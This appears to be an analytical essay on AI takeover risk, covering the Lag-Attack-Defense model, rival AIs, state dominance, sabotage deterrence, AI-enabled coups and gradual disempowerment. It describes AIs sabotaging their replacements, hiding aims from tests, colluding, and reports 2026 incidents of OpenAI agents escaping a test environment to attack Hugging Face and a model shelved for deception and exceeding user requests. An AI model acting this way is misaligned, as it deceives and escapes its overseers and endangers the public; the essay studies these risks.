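A laboratory with a hidden lead of nine or ten months could not necessarily overrule everyone else. It would have to use the lead before its rivals caught up or learned to protect themselves. The outcome depends on the size of the lead and on how long attack and defence take.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this contest into a model in a draft paper. They imagine two power-seeking AGIs, one of which begins its takeoff before the other. The leader tries to disable the follower permanently, and the follower tries to finish a defence before the attack comes. The model has four lengths of time:

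- Takeoff time is how long a new AGI takes to start acting on its own goals and become able to plan an attack or a defence. This is a narrower sense of "takeoff" than the usual one, because it can end before the AI is superintelligent.
- Lag time is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

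Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the leader can strike after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The follower is safe after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels, and one system ends up dominant if:

Attack time < lag time + defence time

Nobody knows these times exactly, so the draft's two numerical examples give each one an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain it is. If we read the figures as days, they work out like this:

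| Example | Lag | Attack | Defence | Leader's average time to spare | Combined standard deviation | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 days | 3.3 days | almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 days | 4.4 days | 0.3% |
| The same, but with a very uncertain attack time | 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 days | 15.3 days | 22% |

In the first example, the leader finishes its attack 57 days before the follower is ready (60 + 3 − 6). The uncertainty is only about three days, so the follower has practically no chance. In the second, the leader is 12 days too late on average and wins only if the times are unusually far from their averages. The third row repeats the second with a standard deviation of 15 days instead of 3 for the attack time. The averages don't change, but the chance of a single winner is about seventy times higher.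 Since nobody has ever timed such an attack, the larger uncertainty is more realistic.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting a single winner, partly because attacking computer systems is often easier than defending them. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will succeed. Heavy investment by both sides can shift the balance towards defence, because the defender may then find and repair nearly every flaw.

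However, the model counts an attack as successful only if it disables the rival for good. A developer that keeps an offline copy of its AI system could restore it even after a devastating computer attack. The leader might also have to seize or destroy the rival's chips, which would take much longer. A lag of a few months could therefore give the leader time for a computer attack but far too little time to achieve dominance.

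### Whether takeoff speed matters

If takeoff time cancels out, a fast takeoff is no more likely to lead to dominance than a slow one. This contradicts Bostrom's argument that a short takeoff lets the leader finish before its rivals begin. In one of his examples, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to reach the crossover, where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. It finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

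Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff changes neither the lag nor how long attack and defence take. But their reply works only because a completed defence in their model never fails, however much stronger the attacker is. They acknowledge that takeoff could matter if the chance of victory depends on relative capability.

Suppose a defence holds against any attacker up to ten times as capable as the defender, and the leader is three months ahead of the defender. If AI doubles in capability every year, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable, and the defence holds. The same three-month lead makes it about 20 times as capable if AI doubles every three weeks, and the defence fails. In this example, faster growth makes dominance more likely, as Bostrom thought.

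Takeoff time also stops cancelling out if the two AIs need different amounts of it. A leader that starts three months earlier but spends four extra months on safety tests will be ready a month after its rival. The model shows only that any effect of speed on dominance has to come through something else, such as a wider gap in capability or a quicker attack.

### Whether the leader would attack

The simplest version of the model also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax this by letting each AI weigh its chance of victory against what it would gain or lose. Suppose an AI values victory at 100 and peace at 50. If it values a failed attack at 0, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it values a failed attack at 45, a chance above 9 per cent is enough. Trade between AIs, or a credible threat of retaliation, would give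 an AI more to lose from a failed attack and make it less likely to attack.

An AI is also less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead. A hidden rival might have finished its defence already, or be about to strike first. Having more rivals makes an AI more cautious, because it has to defeat all of them to dominate. If it had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of defeating them all.

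Resource limits can also change the result. In another of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage makes attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days and the follower's defence is ready after 126.

The model covers conflict between AIs, and its creators doubt that it fits a conflict between AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. An AI that defeated every other AI would still face people who hold territory, weapons and power stations, so it would not necessarily control the world.

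### Rivals that cannot afford to wait

titotal, who expects early AGI to be full of faults, has argued that competition would also force it to act too soon. The argument takes for granted, without endorsing it, the classic picture of AIs that pursue a fixed goal at any cost. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into pencils cannot both succeed, so each is a mortal threat to the other. Every new AGI adds another enemy, and titotal expects a battle royale.

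An AI's successor can also be its enemy. If developers replace a version that wants red paperclips with one that wants blue ones, the old version gets nothing it wants. To avoid this, it must sabotage its replacement, impersonate it, or attack before the change.

In titotal's model, an AI's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the effective number of competing AIs. Suppose the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 per cent, when there is one AI. The growth rates below are invented:

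| Growth per year | Chance of final victory now | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance against humanity doubles, number of AIs grows by half | 1% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Chance against humanity grows by half, number of AIs doubles | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the AI should wait until it can almost certainly defeat humanity. In the second row, its chances never improve, so it should attack at once, however poor they are. titotal points out that, oddly, this gives weak, slowly improving AIs the most reason to attack early. People would then see a series of failed attacks long before one succeeded.

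The first objection is that AIs could wait, and the table shows that waiting is sometimes the better choice. titotal's conclusion depends on rivals multiplying faster than each AI gains power, which fits titotal's view that taking over the world is extremely hard. If takeoff lasted only months, few rivals would have time to appear. An AI could also delay rivals by sabotaging other projects, or by getting a competitor to make a frightening but unsuccessful attack so that people would restrict new AI.

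The model also leaves out AIs with modest goals. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task loses little when a rival appears or a new version replaces it. titotal's argument is therefore best read as an objection to the classic picture. If AIs are as single-minded as that picture requires, and none of them can win quickly, they have strong reasons not to hide for years.

### Bargains and merged goals

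Rival AIs might also make a deal. If one AI has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, fighting would get it 56 per cent of the original total on average (0.7 × 80), and its weaker rival 24 per cent. Both would do better to split everything 70 to 30 without fighting. They could also build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Readers of titotal's argument suggested that an AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips might agree to make purple ones.

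People also have reason to settle rather than fight, yet they still go to war. The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons. Each side has private information about its strength and a motive to exaggerate it, and neither can trust the other to keep an agreement once the balance of power changes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both problems among AIs. If the leading AI's chance of winning will rise from 70 to 90 per cent within a year, that AI has little reason to keep to a 70 to 30 split, and anything the follower concedes now makes the leader stronger.

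AIs might overcome these problems better than people do if they could inspect each other's code, but a modern AI's code reveals little about its goals, which depend on billions of numbers that even its developers cannot fully interpret. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that this opacity, along with the difficulty of measuring AI's capabilities, makes information failures especially likely between AI and people. Two AIs could face the same difficulties unless they became much better at interpreting each other than people are at interpreting them. A joint successor would also be hard to arrange, since each side would have to check that the successor had the agreed goals and then give up its own power.

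A successful merger between AIs would produce a unipolar outcome without a war. Even a looser agreement could threaten people, because AIs that expect to fight each other later can still cooperate against a common enemy. The alliance would be fragile, since any member could win people's trust by exposing the others.

### Copies of one model

The number of separate actors can be much smaller than the number of AIs. A company might run a million copies of one model, but whether they act as a single actor depends on what they want. Copies that all want there to be more paperclips have every reason to cooperate, because it doesn't matter to them which copy makes the paperclips. But if each copy wants to keep itself running or to earn its own reward, the copies are rivals even though they are identical.

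Copies of a model may also receive different instructions. If one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, their tasks conflict, though they could still share a hidden goal from their training. They would find it easier to trust each other than two different models would, because each could predict the other's reasoning by examining its own.

Many copies of one AI model are a weaker defence than the same number of different models. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an attacker needs more time against AIs that have different weaknesses. An attack that exploits one flaw may work against every copy of a model, so an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of defeating one copy might have nearly the same chance of defeating them all. If five companies each run a million copies of their own model, it makes more sense to count about five defenders than five million, and fewer if the companies'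 models share weaknesses.

### How a state might turn AI into dominance

Many governments and AI companies worry less about an AI that takes over by itself than about a rival country that uses one. In their account of the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues list ways in which a state with superintelligence might overcome its opponents:

- computer attacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate
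- missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence
- huge, tightly coordinated swarms of drones
- automated factories that outproduce every other country
- systems that make battlefield information untrustworthy

Some supporters of the doctrine hope to avoid a war. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on AI.

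Amadori and colleagues quote an early version of the doctrine from a pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No company had pulled away by late 2026, but the prediction is about later models, so it could still come true.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the first state to build AGI would dominate. The necessary lead may be very large. If we number successive levels of AI, level 30 might overpower level 15 but not level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to make even with excellent designs.

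Rivals can shorten a lead by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop the most determined operations by the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three and think reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

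An intelligence explosion might answer these objections by creating a huge lead before anyone could react, but it would give a state a decisive strategic advantage only if the state controlled its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good objection to the idea that a state would win the race, but not to the idea that the AI itself would become dominant.

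They also try to show that racing is no longer clearly the best choice. In their first payoff table, two states that both hold back get 3 points each, while a state that races alone gets 4 because it can dominate. They lower the 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful. But if the other state races, racing still earns 1 point and holding back earns 0, so with these payoffs a state never does worse by racing. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back.

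### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model's terms, this was a four-year lag, but the United States did not turn it into dominance. During those years, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and extended its control over eastern Europe.

One reason the United States did not turn its nuclear lead into dominance was that an effective attack would have taken longer to prepare than the lead lasted. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and roughly 200 by the end of 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender. Soviet troops could still have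 advanced into western Europe.

American leaders also had political and moral reasons not to start such a war, so the case cannot show what a more ruthless state would have achieved. It does show that a lead of several years in the most powerful weapon ever built was not enough on its own. The comparison with AI fails in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction:

| Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1949 | Advanced AI | Whom the difference helps |
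|---|---|---|
| A bomb could not design a better bomb | AI can help build better AI | The leader |
| Bombs could destroy a country but not govern it | AI could help watch and run a defeated country | The leader |
| The Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent | America's main rivals in AI have one | The follower |
| Soviet spies obtained the design, but making plutonium took years | A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model at once | The follower |
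| A bomb had no goals | AI might escape its owner's control | Neither state |

The nuclear deterrent may matter most in a conflict between the United States and China. A follower with nuclear weapons can already deter an attack, so the leader must find a way to defeat that deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence almost perfect. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. If a country fired 300 warheads in retaliation and the leader's defences stopped 99 per cent, three would still get through. Even an advantage that looks overwhelming could therefore be too small for a cautious government to use, though an AI that did not care about losing cities might not be deterred.

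### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would act before they knew whether a lead was decisive. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project. They could begin in secret, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from making such a bid.

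AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains why states would have a motive to stop a rival's superintelligence project, whatever they believed about alignment. A state that built superintelligence and controlled it would threaten its rivals, and if it lost control, the AI would threaten everyone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study because it could buy time, but they doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build dangerous AI without huge data centres that rivals can target. Defences against sabotage could also improve until only missiles would work, and a state might fire them at a data centre that it wrongly believed held a rival's most advanced project. Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't believe the threat, or doesn't think superintelligence is important enough for anyone to carry out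 the threat.

Rendall and colleagues add that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think a state might still take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable. They think threats of sabotage are likely in any case, so governments should try to make them more stable.

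Deterrence depends above all on knowing what a rival is doing. METR needed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and records to estimate how much the company's research had accelerated, and its estimate was still uncertain. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information. If AI improved mainly through better software, a rival might notice too late, or attack a project that was not close to superintelligence. Deterrence is more plausible for a takeoff that requires new factories and power stations, because these are visible in satellite images.

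### Takeover by the people who control AI

A group could also use AI to take over its own country, and for that it would not need to be ahead of foreign rivals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained how it might happen. People who seize power have always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could do the work of those people and obey. The report describes three dangers:

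- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to the leader.
- Developers could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government and armed forces later adopt.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and computer attacks.

The first danger requires political authority more than a technical lead. A president who commanded an automated army could use it against the courts or parliament even if another country had better AI. Secret loyalties make the problem of copies much worse, because one hidden instruction could affect every military and police system that runs the same model.

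These arguments concern what AI would make possible, and no one has yet carried out such a coup. Today's models are too unreliable to replace an army, and a secretly loyal one might reveal its instructions by mistake. But the plotters would have a large advantage over a misaligned AI acting alone, because they could test the system openly, correct its faults and use legal authority to deploy it.

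A group that took over one country would still need a decisive lead over other states to take over the world. But Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner recommended partly as a protection against foreign dictatorship, could also empower a dictator at home. Laws requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders would help, as would buying it from several developers whose models differ. A government rushing to stay ahead of its rivals, though, has a reason to use the single best model for every job.

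## What remains of the risk case when each assumption is dropped

Like an AI-enabled coup, several other routes to catastrophe don't require all three assumptions. Each depends on another condition instead, such as institutions that react too slowly or developers who cut corners to keep up.

### Catastrophes that build up gradually

Christiano expects a continuous takeoff, and his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways it could end badly. In one, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, while progress on goals that are harder to measure falls behind. It lowers reported crime without preventing crime, and raises reported life satisfaction without helping people live well. People notice some of the damage and write new rules, but AI also gets better at complying with the rules without serving their purpose. Eventually people can no longer steer society,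 although no AI has attacked them.

In the other story, training accidentally produces AIs that want influence. They behave well because good behaviour earns them more responsibility, so ordinary tests don't remove them. Then a war or a major cyberattack disrupts the world, some AIs stop cooperating, and others find it worthwhile to join them. None of them has to be far ahead of the rest, but they do have to conceal their aims for years, so this story still depends partly on the assumption of near-perfect competence.

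*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, needs no hidden aims at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and any company or country that holds back may lose out to competitors. An invented economy shows how this could happen while people are getting richer:

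| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 1,000 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 180 | 300 |
| Tax on profits, at 20% | 80 | 1,800 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

Wages rise by two-thirds, so few workers would complain. But the government used to get most of its revenue from workers, and now it could almost do without them.

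Citizens would still have the vote, and pensioners already have plenty of political influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could also come to shape culture and politics, so people might lose their influence in several areas at once. This is plausible, but a permanent loss is less so, because people would have to keep missing chances to correct it for many years, even with AI systems that mostly obeyed them available to help.

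The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the classic kind of catastrophe decisive and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

Whether accumulated damage from AI causes collapse depends on how quickly society repairs it. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage a year, society repairs a fifth of the outstanding damage each year, and it collapses if the outstanding damage reaches 60 units. The damage levels off at 50, so society does not collapse. If AI does 20 units a year, society collapses in the fifth year. Most societies have recovered even from terrible wars, so the accumulative case is strongest for harms that also weaken the ability to recover, such as the loss of trust in courts, elections and the news.

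### Faulty AI and the value of warnings

If AI is powerful but makes mistakes, failed takeover attempts may come before a successful one. How much this helps depends on what people do after each failure. If every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and nobody responds, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. If people respond to each failure by halving the next attempt's chance, the chance that any attempt succeeds stays below 2 per cent, however many there are.

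Responding to warnings can also stop them while the danger remains. Suppose 100 of a developer's trial models are misaligned, and that 80 of these hide it badly and 20 hide it well. A test catches 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, and the developer removes the models it catches. That eliminates about three-quarters of the misaligned models, but 18 of the 26 that remain are good at hiding.

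Small failures are already common. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm in the real world. We would expect many small failures if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes reliable, but investigators could easily overlook the few that matter most among so many.

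### Whether several AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single AI takes over, humanity has the same 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs share power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might survive by allying with these AIs, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

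The result depends on how many allies people need, and on whether the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. With ten AIs, the chance of having enough aligned ones is:

| Aligned AIs needed | If each AI's chance is independent | If all ten turn out the same way |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |

If people need three of ten AIs as allies, they are slightly better off with a single AI. If all developers use the same training methods, a flaw in those methods could misalign every system, and having ten would then add no protection.

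The comparison also changes when alignment usually works. If each AI independently has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of at least one being misaligned is 10 per cent with one AI and 65 per cent with ten. Ten AIs would therefore be more dangerous than one if a misaligned AI could release a pandemic that the other nine couldn't stop.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about war between AIs, in which people could die as bystanders. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, a single AI might be the safer gamble. In the most favourable case in the table, where one ally is enough, war would have to wipe out humanity about 85 per cent of the time before a single AI became the better choice.

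In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that hand over more and more of their management to AI because those that do grow faster. The companies trade mainly with each other, in ways that people cannot follow, and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. This failure involves neither war nor a misaligned AI in the usual sense. If one company holds back, others take its place, so fixing any single AI does not solve the problem.

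The shareholders in Critch's scenario also depend on breathable air, and AI that served them well would warn them of the danger and help them agree on limits. The scenario therefore requires people to keep failing to coordinate even when everyone can see the danger. People have often failed in this way over pollution, but they have rarely had so much at stake or such capable advisers.

Competition between developers could cause harm much sooner. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance per year of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 10 per cent a year. If competition makes each developer less careful and doubles its risk, the total rises to about 18 per cent. A single developer with no rivals could take its time, but nobody else could restrain it if it chose to rush.

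Developers describe this pressure themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes.

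The benefits of having several AIs also disappear if the AIs collude. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes hundreds of agents that worked in secret on OpenAI's systems, developed a way to communicate and then acted as a collective, with a kind of selflessness. This is good evidence that a company shouldn't count its own agents as independent checks on one another, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's agents would collude with Anthropic's, because all the agents involved were OpenAI's.

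### How experts divided the risk in 2021

In a survey published in 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. They contacted 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, mostly at leading organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100 per cent between the possible causes:

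| Cause of the catastrophe | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single hostile AI quickly takes over, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 16% |
| Several AIs that seek influence take control, as in Christiano's essay | 16% |
| AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want, also from Christiano | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Even in 2021, the specialists surveyed did not think the danger came mainly from the classic scenario. Someone who put the total risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, accepted these averages and then ruled out the classic scenario would still put the risk at about 8.5 per cent.

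That figure may be slightly too high, since some of the "something else" answers were variations on the classic scenario. The averages also hide large differences between respondents, most of whom had chosen this field because they were worried about it. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so the survey is a poor guide to what specialists think now.

### Which gaps in the basic case depend on the assumptions

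Grace (2022) raises a broader set of objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She summarizes the case as three claims: superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and such AI will be able to take control of the future. She allows for AI to take control either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Seven of her sixteen gaps bear on suddenness, competence or dominance:

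| Gap | How it bears on the assumptions |
|---|---|
| A feedback loop in AI research could be slow | Without a fast loop, AI may not arrive suddenly |
| AI may do only a tiny share of the world's thinking at first | People would gain experience with weak AI before it became powerful |
| Human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, not from individual intelligence | One AI that is smarter than a person is still far weaker than a society |
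| People with AI tools may be nearly as capable as an independent AI | The AI would have less of an advantage |
| Some tasks leave little room to do better than people | Even a superintelligence might fail to predict how people will react |
| Intelligence may matter less than money, allies and legal rights | Being the most intelligent would not be enough to dominate |
| Taking over the world is a costly way to achieve most goals | An AI would try it only if it were so far ahead that takeover was easy |

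Grace illustrates the point about shared knowledge with the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people took several years to build the first nuclear weapons, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann probably could not invent better weapons alone. But this objection is much weaker against a million copies of that AI working together, which is how companies are likely to use it.

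The other nine gaps would remain even if takeoff were sudden and produced one dominant AI. Most of them concern the AI's goals. It might act like a conscientious employee without trying to maximise anything, care only about the near future, or learn human values closely enough that the remaining differences did little harm. If so, a fast takeoff would be much less dangerous than the classic argument implies.

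Grace also points out that the same argument seems to imply that large corporations will end the world. They have more ability than any individual and pursue goals that differ from what is best for humanity, yet we don't expect them to cause such a catastrophe. One explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because AI could remove this restraint. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

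### Carlsmith's argument without the assumptions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a version of the risk case that does not need any of the three assumptions. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case into six claims about the years up to 2070. Each estimate assumes that the claims above it are true:

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
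| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes strategic plans and beats the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that looks good enough to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
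| This power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's claims do not require the AI to improve suddenly or to be superintelligent. The power-seeking can come from many systems that never cooperate, because he counts their combined effect. These systems can also fail often and visibly, since one of the claims involves a trillion dollars of damage, which would be an enormous warning. He gave the next claim 40 per cent, so he expected that people would more likely than not contain the problem.

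Carlsmith thought a sudden takeoff would make containment harder, so the assumptions still affect the size of the risk. If warnings worked so well that the 40 per cent fell to 10 per cent, the total risk would be about 1.3 per cent. If AI advanced too fast for people to respond and that 40 per cent rose to 80 per cent, the total risk would be about 10 per cent.

The estimates are personal judgements, and the one for Carlsmith's first claim may already be out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If we treat that claim as certain and change nothing else, the total rises to about 8 per cent. Carlsmith's argument covers only AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, so it leaves out coups, Critch's companies and the gradual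 loss of influence to obedient AI.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

People who expect gradual progress hope that early failures will lead to better safety in time. An early test of this hope came when over a thousand OpenAI agents coordinated to escape their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for several days, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, calling it "far more severe than previous publicly documented misalignment incidents". She was not sure that people would get another warning as clear before it was too late.

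The attack supports the view that visible failures will come before a takeover, but OpenAI was slow to see this one. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until after someone had notified the FBI. Patel argued that the public evidence was also consistent with some agents having set up hidden copies that kept running inside OpenAI. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if a company cannot rule it out, its monitoring is too weak to guarantee a warning.

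OpenAI responded. It says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, monitoring and alignment training. It delayed some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter rules. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later.

Its closest rival, Anthropic, was under no obligation to stop, and in mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the previous few months had convinced him of the need for "even more prudence". He also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months,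 according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

Christiano had long argued that takeoff would be gradual, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce it. He evidently no longer considered a gradual takeoff a reason to expect enough time to prevent such a loss.

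On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users asked without checking with them. This is the best example so far of the process gradualists hope for. Tests found a fault before release, and the company dropped a product it had planned to launch within weeks. But the tests could catch only faults the model did not hide, and *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable.

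On the same day, leading AI researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, published a warning. Olson reports that they considered an intelligence explosion far from certain but wanted governments to prepare for one. They asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, and ways to pause some kinds of AI work. In the paper, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI was doing 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

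Companies can act within weeks, but laws and treaties usually take years. If time horizons (the length of tasks AI can do) keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 1.5 times as long after the two months it might take to introduce a safety measure, and about 100 times as long after the two years it might take to pass a law. In 2026, progress was gradual enough for one company to pause a training run and cancel a model, but it did so voluntarily, and its competitors were free to carry on.
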